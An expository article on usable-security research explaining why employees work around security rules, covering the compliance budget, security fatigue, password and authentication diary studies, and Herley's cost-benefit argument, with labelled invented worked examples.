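# Compliance budget and security fatigue as explanations for workarounds of security rules

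## Why security rules compete with people's work

Usable security is the branch of computer-security research that studies how people cope with protective measures such as passwords, encryption and access permissions. Much of it concerns workplaces, and one of its oldest questions is why employees who wish their employer no harm break its security rules. The compliance budget and security fatigue are the two best-known answers, and both start from an ordinary situation. For example, an employee has half an hour to get a file to a client. The approved route takes an hour because it requires borrowing an encrypted drive and getting a form signed, while sending the file from a personal email account takes a minute.

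In *Learning from “Shadow Security”*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) analysed interviews with 118 employees of a large multinational company. One employee who had no encrypted memory stick copied files across on an ordinary one and deleted them afterwards, conceding that this "isn't perfect" but was quicker than following the policy. Forty-seven of the 118 described situations in which the prescribed procedure slowed down their main work. The interviewees had volunteered in response to a company newsletter, so the proportion is weak evidence about the whole workforce, but the complaint was clearly not confined to one department.

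### Primary and secondary tasks

Researchers describe the conflict in terms from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use technology. A person's primary task is the work their employer hires them to do and judges them on, such as a customer's quote, a design drawing, or the monthly accounts. The security steps attached to that work are secondary tasks. Kirlappos (2016), in a doctoral thesis also titled *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, takes the distinction from earlier work by Pfleeger and Sasse and defines secondary tasks as steps that a goal requires but that people do not directly see as serving it.

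Sasse, Brostoff and Weirich (2001), in *Transforming the “Weakest Link”*, had already made nearly the same distinction in different terms. Fundamental tasks produce the output someone wants, and enabling tasks must be done first to make the fundamental ones possible. Logging in is the standard example of an enabling task, since people log in only to do something else. They also said that people who cannot see the benefit of an enabling task will regard it as an obstacle and cut it out if they can. If they can't, they will still resent the effort, and the resentment contributes to a general view that security is "not sensible".

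Employees put their primary task before security largely because somebody measures it. Kirlappos and colleagues call it the task on which employees "are ultimately judged". Sasse and colleagues illustrate this with an aircraft designer who uses six computer systems. Company policy requires a different password for each, and she has to change them all every month. One Sunday she comes in to finish a piece of work, cannot recall the password she needs, finds nobody to help her and misses an important deadline. Her boss reprimands her. From then on she keeps her current passwords on a note under her mouse mat, where an industrial spy working as a contract cleaner finds them and downloads confidential drawings.

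The missed deadline was her responsibility and hurt her immediately. The note did her no harm until the spy came along, and most offices never have a spy. Even then, most of the loss falls on the company. The usual fallbacks do little to change this. As Sasse and colleagues remark, a help desk that needs fifteen minutes to reset a password is no use to someone whose important customer wants a quote now.

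A security department cannot count on line managers to push employees toward compliance either, because the managers' own superiors judge them on output too. Kirlappos and colleagues found managers complicit in their teams' unofficial practices for this reason, and the three managers in their sample said they had received no security training.

Employees need not be indifferent to security to work around its rules. In the same interviews, 108 of the 118 employees said they took active steps to protect the information they handled. They may behave differently in practice, but their answers suggest that they accept both obligations, to do their work and to keep information secure. When the two conflict, they have to choose, usually without guidance about which should take priority.

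### Mistakes, workarounds and theft

A workaround is a deliberate departure from a security rule, made to get legitimate work done and without intent to harm. For example, an employee might knowingly break a rule by sending a confidential file to a private address to meet a deadline. An employee who sends the file there after picking the wrong name from a list, or without knowing that it is confidential, has made a mistake, and one who sends it there to sell it to a competitor is committing theft.

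Security researchers often group people by intent alone. In *Mitigating Inadvertent Insider Threats with Incentives*, Liu, Wang and Camp separate malicious insiders from "inadvertent" ones, trusted people who mean no harm but manage security badly, often letting outsiders use their privileges. This division is sensible for catching malicious insiders. It is less useful for explaining why staff break rules, because it groups people who didn't know a rule, for whom an explanation may well be enough, with people who knew it and had a reason to ignore it.

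Workarounds can also help thieves. Kirlappos and colleagues point out that routine rule-breaking creates noise that makes the signs of a real attack hard to detect. The aircraft designer's note shows how a harmless person's shortcut can also give a thief a way in.

The kind of rule determines whether people can work around it. A procedural rule, such as a ban on sharing passwords or an instruction to use encrypted drives, works only if people choose to follow it. An enforced control is a technical or physical barrier that applies whatever people choose. For example, many systems suspend an account after three or five failed logins. Another enforced control, data loss prevention software, helps administrators monitor and control what data users can transfer, in Kirlappos's definition. The employee with the half-past-four problem faces only a procedural rule, because the personal email account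 works.

Most organisations mix the two kinds, and the mixture has effects of its own. The aircraft designer's system accepted only strong passwords and insisted on a monthly change, and she could do nothing about either. Only a procedural rule stood between her and the note under the mouse mat. So the strain that the enforced controls created came out at the one point where the company relied on her goodwill. (A few arrangements sit somewhere between the two kinds. One employee in the multinational explained that in a new wing with shared desks nobody would be able to leave papers out, because nobody could know who would be sitting there tomorrow. No lock is involved, but tidiness no longer depends on anyone's conscience.)

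### How the question moved from careless users to badly fitting rules

In the 1990s, password rules leaned on US federal guidelines, and each recommendation had a good reason behind it. A larger set of characters makes a password harder to guess, frequent changes limit the damage from an unnoticed theft, and individual ownership lets an employer trace who did what. Studies had shown that many people ignored this advice, choosing the shortest passwords they could and keeping them until somebody broke in. Security departments understandably blamed users rather than the rules, concluding that most were "careless and unmotivated". *Users Are Not the Enemy* (Adams and Sasse, 1999) challenged that conclusion.

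In the lecture slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, Sasse traces her study with Adams to the rising cost of password resets at BT, the British telecommunications company. Adams and Sasse received 139 responses to a web questionnaire, about half from employees of one technology company and the rest from users in organisations around the world. They then conducted 30 in-depth interviews at the technology company and a construction firm. They analysed the material with grounded theory, a method in which researchers build categories from what people tell them instead of testing a hypothesis set beforehand.

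The first problem with passwords was that people had too many to remember, and systems kept forcing them to change them. Half of the respondents said they wrote their passwords down in some form. This figure has been repeated for years, but according to a footnote in the printed article, the other half left the question blank, and everyone who answered it said they wrote passwords down. The share in this sample was therefore at least 50 per cent and could be much higher.

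Many people undermined the rules while trying to comply with them. A common method was to keep part of the password and vary the ending (name1, name2, name3), which met the requirement to change it every month. But similar items interfere with each other in memory, so the passwords became harder to recall and people went back to writing them down. One employee said the constant changes led to passwords so simple that a password-guessing program could break them within seconds.

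The findings about teamwork are perhaps the most telling, because the two companies had made opposite choices. The technology company issued individual passwords to employees who worked in groups, but the employees regarded these as incompatible with their work and wanted shared ones. At the construction firm, the department's policy was group passwords, but staff emphatically rejected them for personal material such as email. They wanted the stricter arrangement, individual passwords, because it suited what they were protecting, whereas one would expect them to welcome the looser one if laxity were the explanation.

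Adams and Sasse did not acquit the users entirely, though the title can leave that impression. What people knew about security was poor. One employee thought a wife's maiden name a fairly safe choice. Many took their user ID for a second secret that they had to memorise. Left to their own judgement, people rated personnel files as sensitive and customer databases or financial data as less so. The technology company had insisted on individual passwords partly to hold people accountable, yet most users had never considered that anyone might track what they did. The only one who had thought of it used colleagues' passwords for certain transactions, so that they would take the blame if something went wrong. (He falls outside the definition of a workaround, or at best on its edge. He stole nothing, but shifting blame onto a colleague is not legitimate work.)

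Adams and Sasse traced users' ignorance to security departments, which had adopted the military principle of need-to-know: the fewer people understand a protective mechanism, the harder it is to attack. Since the departments thought users "inherently insecure", they told them as little as possible. Both companies let staff choose their own passwords but seldom told them the known rules for choosing a good one. People who saw no threat and no reason for the security rules put little effort into following them. The departments took this as proof of carelessness and brought in stricter mechanisms, which required still more effort. Adams and Sasse called this a vicious circle. They recommended that security departments explain real threats to staff and design mechanisms around the way people work. They cited the construction firm as evidence that this could work. Protection there was weak, the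 threats were obvious, and people took exemplary care of their own passwords.

The study's size limits what it can show. It also relies on respondents' own accounts of what they did and why, and most people would be glad to blame the system for their behaviour. The study did not compare a group under strict rules with a similar group under mild ones, or count break-ins. The claim that forced changes lower a company's overall security is therefore only a plausible inference from interviews. The study is better evidence of how the trouble arises, step by step, than of how much of it there is.

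Two years later, Sasse and colleagues drew firmer numbers from six months of records from BT's password help desk. Security staff there had blamed the rising number of resets on a few careless "repeat offenders", meaning employees who asked for six or more resets in a month. But 91.7 per cent of resets came from everyone else, and 30 per cent of the repeat offenders' calls came from temporary staff and had mostly administrative causes. The 91.7 per cent is a share of resets and doesn't show how many users never needed one, so it doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that more than 90 per cent of users could not cope with their passwords. It does refute the security staff's explanation. A separate questionnaire, in which BT employees reported an average of 16 passwords each, also counts against that explanation.

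The older view still persists, at least outside the field. Ophoff and Renaud (2021), in *Revealing the Cyber Security Non-Compliance “Attribution Gulf”*, asked 40 members of the public to rank 26 possible reasons why people break security rules, and found that they mainly blamed individual failings or ignorance. One cluster of nine participants ranked dishonesty and habit highest. Another, of six, strongly rejected the idea that security gets in the way of people's jobs. Only three people clustered around the view that staff comply up to a point and then look for workarounds. One of them, who mostly worked from home and was frustrated by the extra rules and slow performance there, described emailing work to a personal address and doing it on a home PC. The method is meant to map the kinds of opinion that exist, so the cluster sizes don't show how common each one is.

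### From passwords to model weights

The same conflict arises in a newer setting, the AI laboratory. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run it. Laboratories therefore have reason to adopt transfer rules, which limit what may leave a protected computing environment, who may move it and whose approval they need. A researcher there who has to send results to a colleague before a deadline is in much the same position as the employee with the client's file.

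Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) argue in *The Compliance Budget* that people will put only a limited amount of effort into an employer's security. Every demand uses some of it up, and compliance falls when it runs out. Security fatigue instead explains noncompliance by a person's state of mind. *'Security Fatigue' Can Cause Computer Users to Feel Hopeless and Act Recklessly* (2016), a release from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as a weariness or reluctance to deal with computer security. If fatigue is the cause, a worn-out person might neglect even a rule that takes almost no effort to follow.

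## How the compliance budget explains refusal

Beautement and colleagues asked 17 employees of two major commercial organisations why they did or didn't comply with security policies. Employees weighed the actual or expected cost to themselves of complying against the benefit, and also considered what the organisation stood to gain or lose. The compliance budget adds to this ordinary cost-benefit reasoning the idea that the costs of separate rules accumulate, so an employee who puts up with each rule on its own may not put up with all of them together. Lecture slides by Sasse, a co-author of the paper, list the costs, and Kirlappos describes in his thesis how they add up.

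### What an employee weighs

Some of the costs are physical or mental effort, such as walking to another floor to fetch an encrypted drive or trying to recall a password. Others come from interference with the primary task, and Sasse divides these into delay, restart and failure costs. An accountant whose computer logs her out halfway through a reconciliation can log back in within ten seconds (the delay), but then she has to find her place in the figures again (the restart). If she has forgotten the password and the help desk has closed, she can't finish the reconciliation that day (the failure).

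Kirlappos adds a classification from earlier work by Weirich, which includes costs that take no time. When a locked-out colleague asks to borrow a password, refusing is quicker than agreeing. But the person who refuses may lose the colleague's trust, which Weirich counts as a social cost, and may look paranoid or unhelpful, which is an image cost. The classification also covers the loss of useful things the security department has blocked, such as working from home.

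The benefits of complying are mostly bad things that don't happen. The employee avoids a reprimand, and the organisation avoids a financial loss or damage to its reputation. Employees discount each of these by how likely they think it is, and since most people have never seen a shortcut lead to a breach, they may well put the likelihood close to zero. (Herley (2009) went further and argued that users who reject security advice are being economically rational.)

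Employees also tend to give less weight to the organisation's benefit than to their own. Kirlappos explains this with the principal-agent problem from economics, in which a principal hires an agent to pursue the principal's interests, but the agent pursues their own. Since employers judge staff on output, an employee can agree that encrypting customer files is worth an hour a week to the company and still think the hour isn't worth it for her.

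An organisation's culture and monitoring affect this calculation. According to *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020), a review of the research, employees who think their organisation is lax about security comply less, and severe punishment can make them give up a forbidden practice. The threat of punishment makes complying more attractive if employees expect to get caught. Kirlappos doubts that they will expect this for long, because an employer can't discipline everyone when most people break a rule, and false alarms from monitoring systems make real violations harder to pick out. Once staff see violations go unpunished, more of them stop complying. Even an effective threat may only produce what the review calls "compliance delay", where people put off complying until the last possible moment.

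### Why perceived cost matters more than measured cost

Sasse's slides rank perceived cost above measurable cost. One reason is that employees don't have the measurements. *By revisiting security training through economics principles* (2020), a post on the research blog Bentham's Gaze, describes how people with limited time and information settle for a good enough decision, using rules of thumb and a quick estimate of the likely costs, gains and losses. An encrypted drive that once failed in front of a client may seem costly for months, even if it has worked every time since. An employee who has never tried the approved route may avoid it because colleagues say it is slow.

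The same measured effort can also feel very different depending on who makes it and when. In the column *Human factors*, Grossman (2009) reports this point from Sasse's work and adds her own examples. Logging on to six machines with six passwords is annoying but probably tolerable once in the morning and once after lunch. It is maddening if the machines log the user out after two minutes without typing. Airport screening is a much smaller burden for a rested passenger travelling alone than for a single parent with three overtired children after an overnight flight.

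Grossman also turned down a ticket for a semi-final day at Wimbledon because she couldn't face the security screening. She grudgingly accepts similar screening at airports, where it gets her somewhere she needs to go. Since the effort is similar, her different choices must depend largely on what she gets in return.

A step that seems pointless can probably annoy people out of proportion to the time it takes. Sasse gives the example of a laptop user who had to create four passwords a year for systems used only once or twice a year. This takes a few minutes, so a security manager who considered only the time would see no problem.

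Researchers can still measure perceived cost. In laboratory studies of security tasks in about 2012, Sasse used a modified NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate how demanding a task felt. The aim was to find a workable balance between ease of use and resistance to attack. Such ratings are self-reported, but they are closer than task times to what employees base their decisions on.

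### How the costs add up to a threshold

Sasse lists separate costs and benefits for passwords, encryption and software updates, but all three draw on the same limited willingness to make an effort. Learning the rules draws on it too. Kirlappos says that generic security training can exhaust employees' limited resources on material unrelated to their jobs. *Costs and benefits of authentication advice* (2020) makes the broader point that neither users nor organisations have unlimited capacity to follow new instructions.

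The compliance threshold is the point at which this accumulated cost exhausts the budget. Beautement and colleagues hold that individuals comply up to that point and that their compliance declines beyond it. The following inequality is a reconstruction of the model from these verbal descriptions:

Σ max(0, cᵢ − bᵢ) ≤ L

Here cᵢ is the cost that an employee perceives in following rule i over some period, such as a week, and bᵢ is the benefit she perceives. The difference, cᵢ − bᵢ, is the rule's net cost. Σ adds the net costs of all the rules, and L is the employee's personal limit for the period. She follows every rule while the total is at or below L. The "max" sets a rule's net cost to zero if its benefit exceeds its cost. Without it, a rule that she is glad to follow would lower the total and make her more tolerant of the other rules, and nothing in the descriptions suggests that this happens.

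The limit varies between people, and from week to week for the same person. Kirlappos says that employees will tolerate less of a burden from security rules when they have a tight deadline. For example, an employee who urgently needs information from a site that the company's web filter blocks may use their own computer instead.

The inequality shows when people have to drop a rule, but predicting which one takes a further assumption. A plausible assumption is that people drop as few rules as they need to get back under the limit, and that they can drop only procedural rules. Enforced controls still add to the total, as they did for the aircraft designer.

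### How a minor rule can displace an important one

Suppose an employee of an insurance company will tolerate 20 points of net security cost a week (all numbers in this example are invented). The computer system makes her change several passwords every month, and she is supposed to lock her screen when she leaves her desk and encrypt customer files before sending them outside the company. These three rules add up to 18 points, so she follows all of them.

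Then the legal department introduces document labels. The word processor now won't save a file until she has picked a sensitivity category for it. Labeling a file takes a few seconds, and she sees no benefit in it.

| Rule | Perceived cost | Perceived benefit | Net cost | Can she skip it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change passwords monthly | 9 | 1 | 8 | No |
| Lock the screen | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Encrypt customer files | 12 | 3 | 9 | Yes |
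| Label every document (new) | 4 | 0 | 4 | No |

The total is now 22. She can't skip the passwords or the labels, because the software enforces both. Leaving her screen unlocked would only lower the total to 21, which is still too much, while giving up encryption would lower it to 13. So she starts sending customer files unencrypted, although she considers encryption the most useful of the four rules and her employer would surely agree. She won't start encrypting again while the labels remain, because the extra 9 points would put her back over the limit.

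The legal department would probably judge the labels a success, since every document now has one. The harm is that staff have stopped encrypting, even though nobody has changed the encryption rule. If the security team noticed, they would have little reason to suspect the labels and might well conclude that staff had become careless.

A deadline could have the same effect without any new rule. If a busy week cut the employee's limit from 20 points to 15, the original 18 points would exceed it, and encryption would again be the only single rule she could drop to get back under the limit. Because employees' limits differ, a company that kept adding small rules would probably see compliance decline gradually as one employee after another reached their limit, even if each of them stopped complying suddenly.

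Kirlappos describes noncompliance beyond the threshold as the only way employees have left to meet the demands of their work. Some rearrange their work to encounter burdensome security mechanisms less often. Others share information informally when access controls keep it from colleagues who need it. But people can also respond without breaking a rule. Sasse's list of longer-term effects includes staff who stop answering email from home, do without a company laptop, avoid working with outside organisations, or leave the company. A security department that counted only violations would record these people as compliant.

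### Spending the budget where compliance matters most

Beautement and colleagues advise organisations to manage the compliance budget as they would a financial one, and to use it where compliance matters most. They point out that compliance can limit how effective security measures are. Strong encryption protects nothing when staff don't use it, so buying a stronger version would waste money if they have already lost patience with the existing one.

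The insurance company could get the employee to encrypt again by withdrawing the labels, which would return the total to 18 points. It could also keep the labels and make encryption easier. Cutting the perceived burden of encryption from 12 points to 9 would bring the total to 19. In theory, convincing the employee that encryption is worth 6 points to her instead of 3 would have the same effect, though persuading her is probably harder than providing a better encryption tool. Beautement and colleagues think that organisations can influence where employees perceive the threshold to be, if they understand how employees decide and what feedback they get from complying.

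Following this advice requires information that most organisations don't collect. A security manager would need to know how burdensome employees find each rule, and Kirlappos notes that organisations rarely check whether their policies suit the work or ask employees for their views when writing them. Managers also can't remove rules that regulators require. The number of these rules is growing, and meeting them leaves little time for adapting policy to the organisation's own risks.

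Grossman thought it fairly easy to see how the idea of a compliance budget could work inside a company but very hard to see how it could work for the general public, because no company has an interest in sparing a person's patience for the other companies that person deals with. A large employer may have the same problem on a smaller scale. If the legal department, the IT department and an important client each impose requirements, each set may be reasonable, but nobody is responsible for the total. A total that suits the average employee will also be too high for anyone who uses more systems or has less time than average.

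### The memory-stick model

A company that wants to predict what its staff will do needs more than general advice. *Modelling the Human and Technological Costs and Benefits of USB Memory Stick Security* (Beautement, Coles and colleagues, 2008) examines a specific case. Its eight authors, including all three who wrote *The Compliance Budget*, presented it at a workshop on the economics of information security and published it as a book chapter the following year.

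Memory sticks involve a conflict between confidentiality (keeping data from people who shouldn't see it) and availability (being able to get it when needed). An employee can use a stick to show a client figures where there is no network connection. If she leaves an unencrypted stick on a train, whoever finds it can read the figures. Encryption protects against this, but if she forgets the password in the client's office, she can't read them herself.

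The researchers based their approach on the kind of macroeconomic models that central banks use for interest-rate policy. A central bank can set an interest rate but can't tell households how much to borrow, so it has to anticipate their response. It also has to balance competing aims, such as low inflation and high employment. Similarly, a security manager can invest in protecting confidentiality or availability, but staff decide what to put on a memory stick and whether to encrypt it. To explore how to build such a model, Beautement, Coles and colleagues drew on empirical data to construct a process model of how employees of a financial services company used memory sticks.

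Under the inequality above, whether an employee encrypts depends on how much of a burden encryption is to her, what she thinks she gains from it, and how much of her limit other rules have already used up. Better technical support would make encryption less burdensome, since a forgotten password would no longer ruin a meeting. Monitoring and sanctions would make compliance more attractive, but only if staff expected to get caught, and any extra checks would add their own burden. These effects follow from the reconstructed inequality and are not findings of the memory-stick study.

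The study is best read as showing that staff behaviour can be included in the same calculation as money and technology. A simulation can show what follows from assumptions about behaviour, but it can't confirm them. *Investments and Trade-offs in the Economics of Information Security*, by Ioannidis, Pym and Williams, developed a related model in which managers and users both appreciate the trade-off between confidentiality and availability. It grouped the model's parameters to represent different types of organisation and compared how these responded to shocks. In such a model, the best policy may differ between a bank and a university.

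The idea reached commercial practice. University College London's *Human-centred security in government and commercial applications* describes how Sasse worked with HP Labs from 2008 to 2012 to build the compliance budget into a large organisational model for predicting what security policies would cost and how well they would work. HP used the approach in a consultancy service, and in 2011 the University of Nottingham used that service to identify which parts of its security needed further investment. University College London wrote this account to demonstrate the impact of its own research. The account shows that organisations found the idea useful enough to sell and buy, but it doesn't report whether the predictions came true.

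### What 17 interviews can show

The 17 interviews, like those by Adams and Sasse, can show what kinds of reasons people give for breaking security rules, but not how common each reason is or whether people acted on it. Later interviews support the basic finding but have the same weakness. *Comply or die is dead* analysed the reasons that 126 employees gave for not complying, and again found that they saw a conflict between security and productive work.

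In *Just Make it Invisible to the User?*, Opdenbusch, Fischer and colleagues observed and interviewed 14 people about encryption software for USB drives that was almost completely invisible to its users. The knowledge of the encryption that participants showed in interviews differed strongly from what the researchers saw when participants used the drives. The study concerned people's knowledge of one tool, not their reasons for breaking rules, but it is a reason not to treat an interview as a record of what someone does at work.

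The budget metaphor makes two claims that go beyond the interviews. The first is that people have some goodwill and will follow rules at a loss to themselves, up to a limit. Encryption cost the insurance employee 12 points and gained her only 3, so she would never have encrypted anything if she had judged each rule separately and followed only those whose benefit exceeded their cost. The second claim is that rules compete, so a new rule can displace an old one whose own costs and benefits haven't changed. An interviewee can say that the total has become too much, but to establish that one rule displaced another, researchers would have to observe the same people before and after the new rule came in, ideally alongside a similar group that didn't get it.

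Money is also an imperfect comparison. A manager can look up how much of a financial budget is left and when the next one starts, but nobody can look up an employee's remaining patience. It isn't clear whether patience recovers overnight, over a holiday or only with a change of job. An organisation can usually move money from one purpose to another, but an employee who is sick of passwords may still be willing to lock a filing cabinet. If so, she has several budgets, and sparing her a password change would not make her more willing to lock the cabinet.

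The explanation can also become circular. If the only sign that an employee has reached her limit is that she has stopped complying, the compliance budget can explain any refusal afterwards but can't predict one. Researchers could avoid this by asking employees in advance to rate the effort each rule takes, then checking whether the employees with the highest totals were the first to stop complying.

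## What security effort costs and when refusing it is rational

Employees' ratings of effort are easier to interpret alongside a record of what they did. For *Authentication Diary Study*, Steves, Chisnell and colleagues (2014) had 23 staff members at NIST record every time they had to prove who they were to a person or a machine over 24 hours. The researchers later interviewed all but one of them. Sasse was on the team, which used the compliance budget as part of its framework, so the study is more useful as a measurement of the burden of authentication than as an independent test of the theory.

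### A day of logging in

The diaries contain 528 authentications, an average of 23 per person, ranging from 4 to 40. About four-fifths were for work. Most involved a computer, an application or email, but people also recorded unlocking their phones and showing a badge to the guard at the gate. Something went wrong in 48 cases (9 per cent), half of them because of mistyped passwords. People usually tried again, and only one entry mentions giving up.

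The true number was probably higher. NIST had partly introduced single sign-on, which lets one login open several systems, and people didn't notice the logins it performed for them. Seven of the 20 people who recorded events on the campus didn't record the guard. Keeping the diary also led a few participants to lock their screens more often than usual that day. All the participants were volunteers, and more than half were researchers with a computer-science background, so the average might be different in an ordinary office.

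The team estimated how long a login takes by adding up standard times for its keystrokes, mouse movements and moments of thought. A practised user needed about 14 seconds to type a user name and password into a web email page, and about 5 seconds with a password manager that was already open. *The Great Authentication Fatigue* (Sasse, Steves and colleagues, 2014), a shorter paper on the same study, gives 10 and 4 seconds. Even at 14 seconds each, 23 logins would take less than five and a half minutes, or just over 1 per cent of an eight-hour day.

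Participants overestimated how much effort they spent on authentication. Before the diary day, many asked for extra forms because they expected to log in far more than 20 times, and afterwards several were surprised at how rarely they had. Steves and colleagues suggest that the emotional load of authentication makes it seem longer and harder than it is.

One of the most common complaints, raised by ten participants, was that computers locked after 15 minutes without input. Some complained because the screen locked while they sat in front of it thinking. Connecting from home took more work. Users had to enter a PIN and a six-digit code from a small electronic token, then a user name and password. The code changed every minute, and if it expired before the system had processed it, they had to start again.

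Passwords for rarely used systems caused a different problem, because they expired even if nobody used them. One participant had considered setting a reminder to renew the travel system password, but worked out that this could mean changing it six times in a year without taking a trip, to avoid 5 to 15 minutes of trouble the next time.

Participants' frustration depended on more than how often logins went wrong. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their frustration at an average of 1.58 for logins that required one item, such as a PIN, and 2.25 for logins that required three. Yet the three-item logins went wrong slightly less often, in 6.7 per cent of cases compared with 8.2 per cent. One person who recorded a single problem all day gave an average rating of 4.67, while another with at least eight problems averaged 1.53. The form labelled the middle of the scale "neutral", and some people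 seem to have read it as moderate frustration, so small differences between ratings mean little. The large differences between people are harder to explain this way, and they fit Sasse's point about perceived cost.

In *A Study of Authentication in Daily Life*, Mare and colleagues (2016) found similar variety outside a single workplace. Their 26 participants used a wearable digital diary to record many kinds of authentication, and differed greatly in both behaviour and opinions. On average, a quarter of their authentications relied on physical tokens such as car keys. NIST's researchers had excluded car keys because a key doesn't prove who is holding it, so the two studies' totals aren't comparable. Their failure rates are of the same order, though. Mare and colleagues report that systems wrongly rejected people in 3 to 12 per cent of attempts, depending on the type of authentication.

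### Why an interruption can cost more than its seconds

The figure of five and a half minutes a day covers only the delay. It leaves out what Sasse's slides call restart costs, which may help explain the complaints. One participant described leaving the computer to fetch the token from a bag and stopping to talk to a colleague in the hallway. By the time the participant logged in, the message they had meant to send had become fuzzy in their mind. Others told Sasse and colleagues that they had logged in and then couldn't remember what they had wanted to do.

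Recalling a password takes mental effort just when the employee is trying to remember the next step of her real work. Fetching a note from a drawer may take longer but leaves her memory free. This would explain why a few participants preferred writing a password down to remembering it, even when the paper took several minutes to find. It would also explain why a password manager might help by more than the nine seconds it saves per login.

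How long the disruption lasts is much less certain. Sasse and colleagues cite research on task switching to claim that an interruption can impair concentration for 20 to 30 minutes. If every login did this, 23 of them would affect more than seven and a half hours, practically the whole working day. But the diary didn't measure concentration, and the largest cluster of logins came at around nine in the morning, when many people had presumably not started anything that a login could interrupt. An average disruption per login would therefore be misleading, because a login before the first task of the day takes up little more than the seconds needed to log in, while one in the middle of a difficult argument may make the person lose track of it.

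Rare failures also add to the total. One participant restored a network device from a backup, after which it no longer accepted the expected password. It took about three hours to discover that the backup had restored a very old password, and a major section of the network was down during that time. Those three hours equal about 33 days of routine logins at the rate above, not counting the time lost by colleagues who couldn't work. Steves and colleagues think that a few experiences like this make people wary of later logins, even easy ones.

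### Work that people put off or gave up

The participants mostly tried to reduce the effort of logging in without breaking the rules. Sixteen wrote down some passwords on paper or in a file, which NIST's policy allowed as long as they kept them safe. Five used a password manager. Some changed all their passwords whenever the shortest-lived one expired, so that they could use the same password on several systems, although NIST trained new staff to use different ones.

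Others rearranged their work. They saved up tasks that needed the same system for one session, or logged in from home well before an urgent request was due, because connecting and installing security updates could take half an hour. Sasse and colleagues object that this makes the order of the work depend on security. For example, a task that could be finished on Monday waits until there are enough others to justify a login.

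Some work was delayed or not done at all. One participant said that if they had an idea at home after hours, they would probably wait until the next day to email it, because a single email wasn't worth fetching the token for. Two people gave up their NIST laptops because the disk encryption required an extra login. People without a laptop couldn't be reached on business trips, and colleagues sometimes waited several days for an answer. Two others said they avoided travelling because of the remote login. Another had stopped developing software with people at other institutions because security restrictions made it too difficult to move the software between them.

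In a 2010 study by Inglesant and Sasse, 32 employees of two organisations kept a password diary for a week. According to Sasse and colleagues, these employees also reorganised their work to log in less often. They still had more passwords than they could manage, even though their employers had introduced single sign-on.

Employees at NIST said they valued the organisation's security too much to endanger it deliberately, so they sacrificed productivity. They were talking to researchers who also worked there, and Steves and colleagues noticed that the employees were cautious about criticising its security, so they may have left out some rule-breaking. Still, they had no obvious reason to invent the returned laptops or the abandoned collaboration. An employer who counts only the time spent logging in will miss these losses, some of which are probably larger.

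### Herley's case for ignoring advice

The diary measures what security effort costs but not what it achieves. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, compared costs with benefits for ordinary internet users. He argued that security experts had judged their advice only by whether it reduced risk, as though people's time were free. By that standard nearly any precaution is worth taking. Herley proposed a stricter one:

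cost of following the advice < Δp × H

Here H is the harm a victim suffers, and Δp is the amount by which the advice reduces a person's chance of becoming a victim in a year. Their product is the harm the advice prevents for the average user. If the burden of following the advice is greater than this, people who ignore it are better off.

His clearest example is phishing, in which criminals use fake messages and websites to obtain passwords. Experts told people to protect themselves by reading web addresses carefully. Herley took an earlier estimate of his own, with Florêncio, that phishing cost Americans $60 million a year, and divided it among the 180 million who were online. He then valued their time at the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour:

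$60 million ÷ 180 million users ≈ $0.33 per user per year

$0.33 ÷ $7.25 per hour ≈ 0.045 hours, or about 2.7 minutes per year

(Herley gives 2.6 minutes, apparently through rounding.) Advice that takes longer than this to follow each year costs more than phishing itself. The limit works out at less than half a second a day, which is too short to inspect a web address.

The calculation overstates the benefit of the advice in two ways. It assumes that careful reading would prevent every case of phishing, and that users bear the whole loss, whereas American banks generally refunded the money. It leaves out the time that victims spend sorting out the fraud, but Herley estimates separately that 0.37 per cent of users fall victim each year and lose ten hours each, an average of 2.2 minutes per user. Adding this to the first figure gives about five minutes a year, or less than a second a day. Reading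 web addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year.

Herley's figures also show why experts and users can disagree about precautions. A warning describes the harm to a victim, but the average user's expected harm is about 270 times smaller because only one person in 270 becomes a victim in a given year. An expert who has just dealt with a victim will naturally find a precaution worthwhile, even if users who have skipped it for years without trouble do not.

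The conclusion holds up well even if the loss estimate is wrong. Losses ten times as high would raise the first limit to 27 minutes a year, or between four and five seconds a day. A more serious problem is that the $60 million is what people lost while taking whatever precautions they already took. Losses might rise if people dropped those precautions, so the calculation can only show that additional ones aren't worth the effort. For many other attacks, as Herley says, nobody knew how often they succeeded, so there was no Δp to put into the formula.

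"Rational" here describes the outcome of a choice rather than the user's reasoning. Herley shows that ignoring the advice leaves the average user better off, but most users have surely never calculated this. Some may skip a precaution because they are lazy or haven't heard of it, and still be right to skip it.

### Where employer and employee part ways

Herley wrote mainly about consumers, and his argument changes in a workplace because the time and losses fall on different parties. A consumer who reads web addresses uses her own time. An employee follows security rules on time her employer pays for, though she also bears the annoyance and the risk of missing a deadline. If her shortcut leads to a breach, the employer bears most of the loss. A bank also bears the loss when it refunds a consumer's stolen money, but that loss is usually limited to the contents of one account, while an employee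 may have access to files worth more than she will earn in her life.

Suppose a company with 1,000 employees requires approval before anyone sends files outside the company (all figures are invented). Getting approval takes each employee five hours a year, and an hour of work costs the company $40, so the rule costs it $200,000 a year. If everyone complies, the annual chance of a serious breach falls from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

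The average employee accounts for one-thousandth of that reduction, so her own compliance lowers the chance of a breach by 1 in 200,000. If there is a breach, she loses her job, which would cost her $100,000. She would pay $50 a year to avoid the delay and irritation of the approval step.

| Per year | If a breach costs $5 million | If a breach costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Loss the rule prevents for the employer | $25,000 | $500,000 |
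| Cost of the rule to the employer | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Loss that complying prevents for the employee | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Cost of complying to the employee | $50 | $50 |

At $5 million, the company and the employee agree that the rule isn't worth following, and Herley's reasoning applies unchanged. At $100 million, the company should want the rule, since it prevents two and a half times as much loss as it costs. What the employee stands to gain or lose stays the same, because she can only lose her job once, and it makes no difference to her whether the company dismisses her or goes bankrupt. Refusing to follow the rule is therefore still sensible for her, but it now costs the company more than it saves.

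The gap is so wide that the employee would still be better off refusing if she valued her irritation at only $1. The example treats her as purely selfish, though, and the people at NIST evidently weren't. They put up with a good deal of effort for their employer's sake, which is the goodwill that the compliance budget describes. A rule like this one depends on that goodwill, because self-interest won't produce compliance without a further reward or penalty.

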